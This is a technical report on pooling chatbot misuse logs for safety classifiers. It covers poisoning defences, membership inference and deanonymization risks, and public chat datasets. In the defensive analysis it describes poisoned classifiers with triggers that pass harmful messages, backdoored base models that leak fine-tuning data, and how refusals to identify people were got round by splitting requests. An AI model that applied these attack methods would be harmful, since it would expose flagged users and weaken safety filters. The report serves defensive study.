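The simplest safeguard is to limit how much of the training set can come from any one contributor. The operator should apply the limit after the variant-writing model has run, for the reason given above.

The operator should also apply the limit within each subject and language. Suppose a contributor supplies 2,000 of a pool's 100,000 examples, or 2%. If 1,000 of those are in Portuguese and the other contributors supply only 100 in that language, it supplies 91% of the Portuguese data and could probably decide how the classifier treats Portuguese speakers. A 20% limit would mean discarding 975 of its 1,000 Portuguese examples. The operator might reasonably prefer to keep them and have a Portuguese-speaking reviewer check a large sample.

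Percentage limits also allow more examples as a pool grows. One per cent of 6,000 examples is 60, but one per cent of 600,000 is 6,000, far more than sufficed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A fixed limit, such as 50 examples, would be safer but would defeat the purpose of pooling. Limits therefore protect better against broad damage than against narrow attacks.

An alternative is to give contributors different weights. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each contributor's data with a small set of examples that the operator trusts. They define the discrepancy dᵢ of contributor i as the largest difference in error that any classifier of the chosen type would show between the two sets. If a classifier does well on the trusted examples but badly on the contributor's, the discrepancy is large. The method then chooses weights αᵢ that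 add up to 1 and minimise

Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ √(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of examples from contributor i. The first term favours contributors whose data resembles the trusted set. The second spreads the weight over many contributors, in proportion to how much data each supplies. The operator sets λ to balance the two.

In the researchers' experiments, this worked better than training on all the data or on only the trusted set. Its main drawback for a pool is that honest data can also look unusual, so a contributor that reports a new kind of abuse or serves a country missing from the trusted set could receive a low weight.

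Theory also supports recording who supplied each example. If an adversary can corrupt each example in a single merged dataset with probability α, then in some cases no training method can reduce the error below α/(1 − α), however much data it has. At α = 5%, that is about 5.3%. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that this limit does not apply if the adversary corrupts data from fewer than half of the contributors and the method treats each contributor's data separately. The error can then approach the best possible as each contributor supplies more data. They also proved that merging all the data first cannot give this guarantee, even with a robust training method.

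Their proof assumes that all honest contributors draw their data from the same distribution. AI providers' data comes from different distributions, since one provider may serve programmers and another teenagers. The result still adds to the case for recording each example's source. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) likewise recommends keeping each source's data in its own sandbox and using an outlier-resistant method to combine the sources' influence on the model. A similar approach can limit poisoning when contributors train a model jointly without exchanging their logs.

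### Testing by subject, language and contributor

The operator can look for narrow damage by testing the classifier on harmless messages grouped by subject, language and format. Each group can be small. If the false positive rate in a subject rises from 1% to 47%, as in the weakest of the subject attacks, a test of 30 messages on that subject will produce about 14 flags instead of the expected none or one.

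The number of groups is a bigger problem. A hundred subjects in 20 languages and five formats make 10,000 combinations, or 300,000 messages at 30 each. Scoring that many takes little compute, but someone has to collect them from a source that no contributor controls. An attacker could also choose a target that is not on the list, such as the name of a small company. The operator should keep the test messages secret and change some of them regularly.

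When a test shows a problem, the operator can look for its source by retraining the classifier several times, leaving out one contributor's data each time. This applies the 2008 defence to contributors instead of single messages. In an invented example with four contributors, the operator notices that the new classifier flags too many harmless questions about law.

| Data used for training | Harmless legal questions flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
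|---|---:|---:|
| All four contributors | 31% | 4% |
| Without A | 30% | 5% |
| Without B | 2% | 6% |
| Without C | 32% | 4% |
| Without D | 29% | 11% |

B's data appears to cause the false alarms, and the operator should examine it before using it again. The table does not prove that B acted maliciously, because B may have mislabelled a batch of legal questions by accident. D's data is valuable because the classifier misses many more jailbreaks without it.

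With ten contributors, this requires eleven rounds of training, which should be practical for a classifier that learns from a few thousand examples. Results vary by chance between rounds, so the operator should repeat any round whose results look suspicious. The approach has the advantage of testing each contributor's data in combination with the rest, where the effect Clarke and colleagues found would appear.

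Removing one contributor at a time can fail if two contributors have the same bad data, because the other's copy remains. The two might have colluded, or one might have copied the other's labels. With ten contributors, testing the removal of every pair would take another 45 rounds. The main limitation is that the method can find the source of a problem only if the problem shows up on the test messages.

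Filters that inspect the examples themselves are not a reliable substitute. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) found that a malicious contributor could make a chat model leak more of other contributors' data, and that the best filter tried missed most of the poisoned examples.

The operator also can't rely on inspecting the classifier after training. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned language models, including some that labelled harmful messages safe when a trigger was present. No method they tried reliably recovered all the triggers from the models without the training data. A pool's operator is in a better position because it still has the data, but a developer that receives only the finished classifier has to trust the operator's checks.

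### Staged release and rollback

Even thorough tests will miss some problems, so a provider should release a new classifier in stages. It can first run the new classifier alongside the old one on real traffic, acting only on the old one's decisions. Staff can then examine groups of messages in which flags have suddenly increased, including groups that nobody thought to test. If they find nothing wrong, the provider can let the new classifier decide for 1% of users, then for more.

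These checks delay the response to new jailbreaks, and speed is the main attraction of Rapid Response. A temporary filter could help until the checks are finished. Peng and colleagues also tested text patterns that a language model wrote to match example jailbreaks. With one example of each kind, these patterns reduced the success rate of similar jailbreaks more than fifteenfold, but they worked less well against modified versions. An engineer can read such a pattern, see roughly what it will block, and delete it once the retrained classifier has passed its tests.

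If a problem appears after release, the provider can return to the previous classifier. To do so safely, it needs to keep earlier versions and a list of the examples each was trained on. The list should link every variant to the submission it came from, because removing a tainted jailbreak does little if its variants remain. The provider can then delete the affected data and retrain from the last version trained without it. Continuing to train the poisoned classifier on clean data is less reliable. In one of the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further clean training weakened the planted behaviour only slowly.

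Going back to an older classifier also reopens the service to every jailbreak the newer one had learned to stop, so the provider may need temporary filters again until it has retrained. If the logs are pooled, the pool's operator would also have to warn every developer that had trained on the tainted examples or received the classifier. Some developers may have merged the examples into their own training sets months earlier, and could remove them only if they had kept the pool's record of where each example came from.

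## Inferring whose conversations trained a safety classifier

A classifier trained on misuse logs can reveal information about the people in those logs, even to someone who can only send it messages. In membership inference, an attacker submits a text they already have and judges from the classifier's output whether that text was in its training data.

### Why membership is sensitive

Anyone who learns that a conversation was among the unsafe examples used to train a safety classifier also learns that someone had this conversation with a chatbot and that a provider labelled it as abuse or as a sign of crisis. An employer or a court might take the label seriously even if it was wrong. By comparison, finding out that a news article was in a chatbot's training data reveals very little about its author.

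The attacker needs a conversation's text and some way to link it to a person, which rules out most strangers. But a former partner may have copied a conversation from a shared laptop, and a thief may have an archive of chats that doesn't show which ones the provider flagged. Some people also describe their troubles to a chatbot and post the same account on a forum. Working out who wrote an anonymous text is a separate problem.

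### How the attack works

Training reduces a classifier's loss on its training examples, so the classifier tends to be more confident about those than about new ones. The simplest attack uses only the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. This works poorly because a classifier will be confident about an obvious scam whether or not the scam was in its training data.

A better attack compares the target with a reference classifier that did not train on the text:

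score = ln p(target) − ln p(reference),

where each p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A high score suggests membership. Here are four invented messages, all correctly labelled "unsafe":

| Message | In the target's training data? | Target's probability | Reference's probability | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Obvious scam | Yes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Obvious scam | No | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
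| Borderline request | Yes | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Borderline request | No | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

It is almost impossible to tell which of the two obvious scams was in the training data, because any good classifier recognises both. It is easy to tell with the borderline requests, because the reference classifier has learned no general pattern that marks them as unsafe. If the target classifier is confident that one is unsafe, it has probably memorised that example.

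Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) built an attack based on this idea in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*. Their attacker poses as an ordinary user, sends complete conversations to the classifier, and sees the probabilities it gives to "safe" and "unsafe". A third classifier, trained on separate data, first picks out the borderline candidates, which are the conversations where it gives the correct label the lowest probability. The attacker then calculates the score only for these.

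### What the experiments found

The researchers fine-tuned four open models, three from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. They used five public datasets to cover three kinds of input:

- single requests
- longer conversations, including jailbreaks spread over several turns
- bundles of conversations by one person, in which the unsafe examples came from people seeking emotional support or in therapy.

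For each kind of input, the researchers trained two classifiers on separate sets of examples and used each as the reference for attacking the other. This is a clean experiment, but it gives the attacker an unusually good reference. They note that a real attacker could use a public safety classifier such as Llama Guard, but that would match the target less closely.

One measure of the attack's success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training set gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. In all four models, the AUC was highest for the 10% of examples the classifier was least confident about. For unsafe bundles of conversations, it exceeded 0.75 when the attacker selected borderline examples.

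Subjects that people disagree about also leaked more. The AUC for requests about controversial topics ranged from 0.66 to 0.73 across the models, and the AUC for hate speech reached 0.74 in one model. Financial crime and drug abuse, which are easier to define, leaked less.

People whose messages a provider flagged by mistake may be especially exposed to this kind of inference. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) notes that models memorise mislabelled and unusual examples especially strongly. If a provider labelled a trainer's request for a sample scam message "fraud", the classifier could not learn that label from the general pattern of harmless requests and might have to memorise it. The trainer could then be easier to identify as a flagged user than an actual fraudster would be.

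The results also depended on how the researchers trained the classifiers. Lightweight fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model's weights unchanged, while full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. For single requests, the standard attack, which does not select borderline examples, recovered 9% to 17% of the training examples after lightweight fine-tuning and 33% to 49% after full fine-tuning. For the longer conversations, it recovered at most 13% with either method.

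### What a 19% recovery rate means

The paper's main result is that an attacker could recover 19% of the conversations flagged as showing distress, at a false positive rate of 5%. For an attack, the false positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that the attacker wrongly identifies as members. As with a classifier's flags, the share of identifications that are correct also depends on how many of the candidates really are members. With 1,000 candidates, the results would be:

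| Candidates in the training data | Correct identifications | Wrong identifications | Share correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | about 2 | about 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 19 | 45 | 30% |
| 500 | 95 | 25 | 79% |

An attacker who tests a large collection of stolen chats would mostly accuse the wrong people, but one who already has good reason to think that a provider flagged the conversations would usually be right. In each row, the attacker misses 81% of the conversations that were in the training data, so a negative result is only weak evidence that someone's conversations were not used.

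According to the abstract, 19% is 3.5 times what state-of-the-art attacks recover on their own, which would mean the standard attack recovers about 5.4%, hardly better than guessing. In an appendix table, however, the standard attack already recovers 16% to 19% of these examples from three of the four models after lightweight fine-tuning. The 19% figure is therefore more credible than the 3.5-fold improvement.

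Only 20 borderline examples were selected per label, so a single example can change a rate by several percentage points. A rate measured on borderline examples is also not a direct measure of the rate for the rest of the training data. The distress conversations were crowd-sourced dialogues and therapy transcripts, not chatbot logs. Each classifier was trained on only 800 examples, and a production classifier trained on far more data might memorise less of it.

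A separate test suggests that the weakness extends beyond these datasets. Hughes and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish posts in a Reddit forum about depression from posts in forums about other conditions. Selecting borderline posts raised the attack's AUC from 0.61 to 0.87 for one classifier and from 0.65 to 0.87 for the other. The attack identified 37.5% of the borderline training posts at a false positive rate of 5%.

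An attacker with several conversations by the same person can combine their test results. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) takes this approach with text-generating models, testing for an entity's data instead of a single text. Suppose the attacker tests ten of a person's conversations and concludes that the person's data was used for training if at least three test positive. If the tests are independent, the attacker reaches this conclusion 29% of the time when all ten conversations were in the training data and 1.2% of the time when none were. The conclusion is therefore about 25 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, compared with about four times for a positive test on one conversation.

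### What changes when several companies contribute

Hughes and colleagues also trained a combined classifier on 5,000 examples of all three kinds of input. After lightweight fine-tuning, it leaked modestly less than the separate classifiers. After full fine-tuning, combining the data gave no protection, and the AUC approached 0.80 in several cases.

This classifier's training data combined different kinds of conversation, not data from several companies, so the experiment does not cover an attack by a contributing company. A contributor would have advantages over an ordinary user. It could train a good reference classifier on its own logs, and since it knows its records are in the pool, it could use them to see what scores members typically get.

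A contributor could also add examples that make other companies' records easier to identify. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a simple classifier that gives each message the majority label of the three most similar training examples. To find out whether a particular message is in the pool with the label "fraud", an attacker adds one copy labelled "fraud", one copy labelled "safe", and a slightly altered copy labelled "safe".

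If the original is in the pool, the three closest examples are the original and the two exact copies, and "fraud" wins by two votes to one. If it is not, the altered copy is the third closest example and "safe" wins. The classifier's answer therefore reveals whether the original is in the pool.

Neural networks don't follow such a simple rule, but the attack still works on them. By planting eight examples, 0.02% of an image classifier's training set, Tramèr and colleagues raised the share of targeted images they could identify from 7% to 59%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The planted examples increased the risk most for records that had been safest before. An attacker who controlled half of the data, such as one of two equal contributors, could reduce the attack's error rate across all of the other party's records by a factor of eight.

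Planted examples have a similar effect on models that generate text. Furukawa and Oprea added 50 examples that taught a model to respond to the name of a topic with a question about it. They could then extract 8.8% of other contributors' questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%. Since a safety classifier outputs only a score, the attack by Tramèr and colleagues is the greater concern for a pool. Safeguards against poisoning, such as limits on each contributor's examples and checks on labels, therefore also protect flagged users' privacy. Limits alone may not be enough, because eight examples would fit within almost any limit.

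### When similar messages are in the pool

Many users find the same jailbreaks online and send them with small changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* that near-copies can make membership inference attacks unreliable. They tested a text-generating model on news articles that were not in its training data but had close variants there. An attack set to a false positive rate of 1% wrongly identified 99.7% of these articles as training data.

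For a news-topic classifier, by contrast, adding an article made almost no detectable difference when the training data already contained paraphrases of it (AUC of 0.53). A positive result for a popular jailbreak may therefore show only that someone sent something similar. This gives a flagged user some deniability, but it could also lead an attacker to accuse a person whose message never reached the pool. Someone who wrote a long, personal account of a crisis lacks this deniability because the account has no near-copies.

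In an experiment with images, Liu and colleagues found that near-copies with conflicting labels increased leakage. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Correctly labelled near-copies reduced it from 0.55 to 0.11, while copies with the wrong label raised it by 0.24. Contributors that label the same kind of message differently could increase leakage by accident. A pool should keep conflicting labels on record, as explained earlier, but its operator has a privacy reason to resolve them before training.

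Deliberate poisoning can also mislead the attacker. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that planted examples could make membership tests on language models do much worse than guessing for chosen texts. A positive result is therefore weak evidence against anyone if an adversary might have contributed to the pool.

### Filtering, noise and hidden scores

The most obvious defence, removing vulnerable examples before training, would also remove the difficult cases from which the classifier learns most. Hughes and colleagues compared borderline examples with the others in three numerical representations of the text and found no statistically significant difference, so a filter that looks for unusual content would miss them. An operator could instead find them with a separate classifier, as the attacker does.

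Adding random noise to the classifier's outputs worked better. Small amounts reduced the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by less than one point. With more noise, the AUC for the smallest Llama model fell from 0.87 to 0.70, which is still well above guessing. The provider can add this noise without retraining the classifier.

If the provider generates new noise for each answer, an attacker can send the same conversation repeatedly and average the results. Averaging a hundred answers would reduce the noise to a tenth. The provider could prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same text, although an attacker might get round that with trivial changes such as an extra space. Limiting queries would help against both methods.

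Most chatbot users see only a reply or a refusal, not the classifier's probability score. Hiding the scores defeats the attack described above, but *Have You Ever Seen Them?* cites earlier work showing that labels alone can reveal whether an example was in the training data, because models behave more consistently on training examples than on new ones. An attacker could, for example, send 50 slightly altered versions of a message and count how many the provider refuses. This takes more queries and gives the provider a better chance of noticing.

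Hughes and colleagues did not test differential privacy in training, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the classifier.

### Repeating and rewording rare examples

Repeating scarce unsafe examples to balance the training data exposes the people who wrote them. When Hughes and colleagues included each training example twice, the average AUC for borderline examples rose by 0.11. With four copies, it rose by 0.14, and the AUC reached 0.955 in one case. For other examples, the AUC stayed between 0.50 and 0.59.

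Near-copies can hide a record when they would be in the training data with or without it, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. In the experiment with repeated examples, removing a message would also have removed its copies, so the classifier's behaviour depended heavily on whether the message was included. A jailbreak that a hundred people sent is therefore relatively safe to include, but an operator should avoid repeating one person's message a hundred times.

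Paraphrasing is a better way to get more examples than copying. Hughes and colleagues added examples reworded by a language model, which lowered the AUC for borderline examples by 0.08 to 0.10 and made the classifier more accurate than training on the original set alone. They suggest that the classifier learns the general idea from several wordings and memorises each one less.

The instructions given to the rewriting model also matter. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned text-generating models on 5,000 artificial medical records and 100 planted records that each contained an invented medicine. They measured how readily the models predicted the invented names.

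| Treatment of the records before training | What happened to the invented medicine | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing names, addresses and similar identifiers with placeholders | Stayed in the record | Little |
| Paraphrasing while keeping every medical fact | Usually stayed in the record | Intermediate |
| Rewriting with instructions to replace rare or distinctive details | A real medicine often took its place | Better than plain paraphrasing |

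Stronger rewriting models generally protected privacy better. Five different rewrites of each record were no better than one rewrite used five times, so replacing distinctive details may matter more than having many versions. But this result comes from models that generate text and may not hold for classifiers.

Rewriting a misuse log in this way could also remove what made a message unsafe. Changing the name of a town in a conversation about self-harm is safe, but changing the method the user mentioned might alter the risk. An unusual phrase in a jailbreak may be what makes it work. Reviewers would need to check that the label still fits the new text.

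An operator could test rewritten data with little effort by asking a language model to judge how private the data is. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the model's judgements correlated strongly (0.89) with the leakage they later measured. The same language model was a poor judge of usefulness, because the rewrites it rated highly for quality tended to produce less capable models.

### Measuring leakage from a pool

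The operator of a pool should attack its own classifier before releasing it, but the choice of test messages can easily distort the result. If the members come from one company's logs and the non-members from another's, the attack may only detect differences between the companies' formats or users. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) shows that such differences can make leakage look much worse than it is.

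The operator can avoid this by randomly holding back some of each contributor's records before training. If a contributor supplies 1,000 conversations, 900 can go into the training set and 100 can serve as non-members from the same source. The operator should also remove near-copies that appear in both groups.

An average over all the records would hide the people at greatest risk. For example, if an attacker could identify 50 of 10,000 flagged users with near certainty but did no better than guessing on the rest, the average AUC would be very close to 0.5. The operator should report results separately for borderline messages, for messages that reviewers labelled differently, and for each contributor. These results would also help show regulators whether the classifier counts as anonymous under European law.

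### Recovering text from a classifier

Membership inference can only confirm that a text the attacker already has was in the training data. Reconstruction, which tries to recover text the attacker does not have, is difficult with classifiers because classifiers are trained to predict the label, not the words of the message.

Elmahdy and Salem (2023), in *Deconstructing Classifiers*, tried to recover one missing word from short sentences they had planted in the training data of classifiers for reviews and Reddit comments. With full access to the weights, they replaced the part of the classifier that outputs a label with the part that its base model, BERT, had used to predict missing words, which gave them a ranked list of candidates. They then inserted each candidate into the sentence and reranked the list by how confidently the original classifier gave the correct label.

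One planted sentence was "My social security number is 1974". When it appeared five times in the review classifier's training data, the correct number ranked 547th on average, out of a vocabulary of about 22,000. With 100 copies, it ranked 158th. An attacker who already knew the rest of the sentence and its label would still have needed hundreds of guesses. Recovery worked better when the researchers planted several versions of the sentence with different last words and labels, which is another reason to resolve conflicting labels.

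Later research has tried to approximate the whole training set. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They then searched a large public collection for texts that would move the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones if used for training. A news classifier trained on 1,000 of these texts was 80% accurate, compared with 88% for one trained on the real data and 65% for one trained on randomly chosen texts.

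The method selects texts that were already public, so it does not recover anyone's messages. It mainly suggests that someone with the weights of a classifier trained on pooled data could learn what kind of data the contributors had supplied. *WARP* (2026) describes a way to use a model's weights to estimate the proportions in which its developer mixed several datasets. A recipient with samples of each contributor's data might use something similar to estimate how much each had supplied, which some contributors would consider a trade secret.

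### When recipients get the weights

A pool's operator can let other companies query a classifier that it runs, or send them the weights. Sending the weights removes several of the protections described above. A recipient can turn off the noise, read the exact probabilities, and run millions of tests without anyone noticing. If someone later discovers a better attack, the operator cannot withdraw the copies.

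The weights can also make it easier to find a reference model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the public model the developer started from. For text-generating models, the attack needs no extra training and only one pass per text through each of the target and reference models. A base model that can already label messages as safe or unsafe might serve as the reference for a safety classifier.

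Earlier versions of the classifier could be even better references. If an operator adds new logs each month and sends out the updated weights, a recipient can compare the June and July versions. If only the July version is confident about a borderline message, that message was probably among the new logs. Less frequent updates would make the comparison less informative by combining more changes, but they would also delay protection against new jailbreaks.

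The source of the base model also affects the risk. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studied text-generating models whose original developer had secretly trained them to reveal later fine-tuning data. Under ideal conditions, the attack could extract up to 94.9% of the fine-tuning queries. A classifier that learns only to predict labels should be much less exposed, but a pool's operator should still start from a base model it trusts and calculate the loss only on the labels, not the conversation text.

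If the operator keeps the weights private, the small providers that pooling should help most would have to send all their users' messages to the operator for classification, including the harmless ones. That could expose far more people than the training data does, so an operator may reasonably decide to share the weights if its classifier resists membership inference well.

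## Public chat logs: releasing real conversations, harmful ones included

LMSYS-Chat-1M, ToxicChat and WildChat are the public datasets closest to a shared store of misuse logs. They contain messages that real users sent to chatbots, with labels on the harmful ones. Developers have trained safety classifiers on these datasets, and researchers have measured how much they reveal about the users. Unlike a pool of misuse logs, they consist mostly of harmless messages, and the users agreed to publication.

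### Where the conversations came from

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try 25 language models without registering. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled opening messages from a public demonstration of Vicuna, one of those models, and labelled many of them by hand. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) published conversations with OpenAI's models from users who had agreed to publication in return for free access.

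| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ToxicChat | WildChat, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | 30 March to 12 April 2023 | April 2023 to April 2024 |
| What users accepted | Terms of use that allowed release | A notice reserving the right to distribute conversations | An agreement, then a pop-up about publication |
| Size | 1,000,000 conversations | 10,166 messages | 1,039,785 conversations |
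| Flagged as harmful | 5% of conversations | 7.1% of messages | 10.5% of user messages |
| Removal of personal data | The team dropped conversations in which it found any | The team deleted what it found by hand | Software deleted names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar items |
| Access to the harmful part | Anyone who accepts the licence | The team planned a request form | On request since 2024 |

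The shares of harmful content in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are not comparable. The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure counts whole conversations with at least one flagged message, while the WildChat figure counts individual messages flagged by either of two automated tools. In WildChat, one tool flagged 8.1% of user messages and the other 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were harmful, so a pool that accepted only messages flagged by both tools would lose much of the abuse.

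The datasets also cover a narrow range of harms. Sexual content made up 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in WildChat, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has only 863 conversations flagged for self-harm. Neither dataset has a label for fraud, so the parcel scam described earlier would probably count as harmless.

Free, anonymous services may also attract unusual users. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) suggest that some people made forbidden requests through WildChat so that OpenAI could not ban them. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as a record of people testing models, with many hostile and explicit prompts near the start of conversations.

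WildChat's two-step consent is the clearest of the three, but users could consent only for themselves. Some pasted in work emails or reference letters that named other people. This problem would be worse in misuse logs, because a conversation about harassing someone often names the victim.

### Where the releases stand now

LMSYS-Chat-1M was still in use in September 2026. Its licence forbids downloaders from identifying people in the data or sharing copies, and lets the team demand that they delete their copies. ToxicChat's team released a revised version in January 2024.

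In 2024, WildChat's maintainers moved the flagged conversations to a separate version that researchers must request. The dataset has grown considerably, and the open part of the latest release, WildChat-4.8M, contains about 3.2 million conversations up to July 2025. Its licence lets anyone copy and reuse them with attribution. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later traffic that did not look like ordinary conversation, and used only the data from before September 2024.

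People can search the data without downloading it. *WildVis* (2024) presents a public website for exploring WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, including the conversations of individual users. An early version received more than 18,000 visits in two months.

### What real conversations did for classifiers

Lin and colleagues tested existing detectors, most of them built for social media, on ToxicChat. They also trained one copy of a small language model on six older datasets combined and another copy on half of ToxicChat, then tested both on the other half.

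| Detector | Harmful prompts found | Flags that were correct | Jailbreaks found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 11.7% | 84.3% | 10.5% |
| Google's Perspective | 2.7% | 90.9% | 1.2% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% | 60.5% |
| Model trained on six older datasets | 37.2% | 50.2% | 5.1% |
| Same model trained on ToxicChat | 68.7% | 75.9% | 83.5% |

The F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), is a common way to combine the first two columns, where P is precision and R is the share of harmful prompts found. Training on ToxicChat raised the F1 score from 42.7 to 72.1 out of 100. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to style. People on social media state their views, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a polite request for a racist story contains little that an older detector would recognise.

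The comparison favours ToxicChat, because its training and test messages were collected from the same website in the same two weeks and labelled by the same labellers. The comparison is good evidence that chatbot data helps a chatbot's classifier, but weaker evidence that one company's logs would help another company's classifier.

Zheng and colleagues obtained a similar result with LMSYS-Chat-1M. They trained Vicuna to explain why a message broke the rules, using up to 1,000 flagged messages for each of five kinds of harm. Vicuna's F1 score, which can range from 0 to 1, rose from 0.35 to 0.65, close to the 0.71 of GPT-4, a much larger model. GPT-4 wrote the explanations used for training, so Vicuna may partly have learned to imitate it. The test had only 110 messages, which the researchers chose because an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation tool missed them.

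Newer research also uses these datasets for their harmless messages, which a pool of misuse logs would lack. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues built classifiers for their membership inference experiments and took many of the safe conversations from WildChat.

### Details left in the text

Zhao and colleagues removed personal data from WildChat using their own rules and Presidio, a free Microsoft tool. Mireshghallah and colleagues then ran a commercial detector on a sample of 5,000 English conversations and found personal data in over 70% of queries.

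That figure overstates the exposure of real people, because the detector also flagged invented characters' names and labelled some code as web addresses. But when the researchers checked the rarer categories, such as email and home addresses, almost all the labels were correct, and many of the details belonged to real people. They also found a passport number and access keys for online services. About half of translation requests contained personal data, probably because people paste in whole letters and documents.

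Almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences. Software that looks for identifiers is not designed to catch these mentions. For example, a person who asks how much cannabis to put in a drink reveals a habit without giving a name. That information remains after identifiers are deleted, and it becomes harmful once someone works out who wrote the message.

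Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested how easily someone who knew a few facts about a WildChat conversation could find it. They split each conversation into separate facts and gave a search program three of them, reworded. The program looked for the closest match to each fact and chose the conversation with the most matches. It found the right one 97% of the time in the original data and 82% of the time after a commercial tool had removed the personal data. Repeated rewriting by a language model reduced the rate to 65%.

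The attack identifies a conversation rather than a name, and it requires the attacker to already know three things the person told the chatbot. A stranger would rarely know them, but a partner, colleague or victim might, and could then read the rest of the conversation.

### How clues add up to a name

Suppose a flagged user mentions a town of 40,000 people, a job as a nurse, twins and a choir. If 1% of residents are nurses, 3% have twins and 2% sing in a choir, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of residents who fit is

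40,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.24.

Someone who matches the clues is therefore probably the only person who does. None of the clues is a name or number that ordinary software would delete. Until recently, the main protection was the hours an investigator would need to match the clues to a person.

Language models that can search the web have greatly reduced the cost of identifying people from anonymised text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the posts of 338 Hacker News users who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked a model to identify the person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

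People who publicly link their accounts are easier to identify than most. Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify people from real interviews, using a set Anthropic published in December 2025 in which an AI system questioned 1,250 professionals about their work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had already selected 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and matched six of them to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged nine identifications correct and two wrong.

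The rate is much lower across all 1,250 interviews, where *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) found matches for 43, or 3.4%. Scientists are easier to find because they publish descriptions of their projects. In all three studies, the researchers had to judge the matches themselves because nobody had a list of the interviewees' names.

To be certain of the correct identities, Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models identified up to 48% of them. Three models that anyone can download identified between 15% and 28% without searching the web, because they already held enough information about the people. When the researchers masked names, organisations and similar items in a sample of interviews that the models had identified, at least one model still identified 85.3% of them.

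AI providers can train their models to refuse requests to identify people, but this is a weak defence. Li got round refusals by splitting the work into harmless-looking searches. Wen and Li found that instructions to protect privacy cut correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search. Two of the five most successful models can run on a private computer, where the attacker chooses the instructions.

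None of these studies used flagged conversations. A request for a scam message may contain few clues to the writer's identity, while someone who describes a personal crisis may give dozens, so the people in a pool who most need protection could be the easiest to identify. Naming the wrong person from a misuse log would also be a false accusation, and about one in ten of the names in the Hacker News experiment was wrong.

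WildChat includes a hash of each user's internet address, which links conversations from the same connection and makes it easier to combine clues from them. Zhao and colleagues wrote that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual, but they acknowledged this possible link. An attacker could also recover an internet address of the older type by hashing all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values and looking for a match, unless the publisher has mixed a secret value into the hash. A pool's operators could instead give each user a random number or leave the conversations unlinked.

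### What stronger rewriting can do

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared ways of protecting 53 of Anthropic's interviews that models had matched to a person or small group. Three models then tried to identify the speakers again.

| Treatment | Identified by each model, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
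| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Targeted rewriting (AURA) | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Word replacement with strong differential privacy | 0 | 0% |
| Word replacement with weak differential privacy | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA, the researchers' own method, first uses a model with web search to list the details that could identify the speaker. It then masks those passages, writes several sets of replacements, and chooses the version that reveals the least. If two versions are equally private, it keeps the more useful one.

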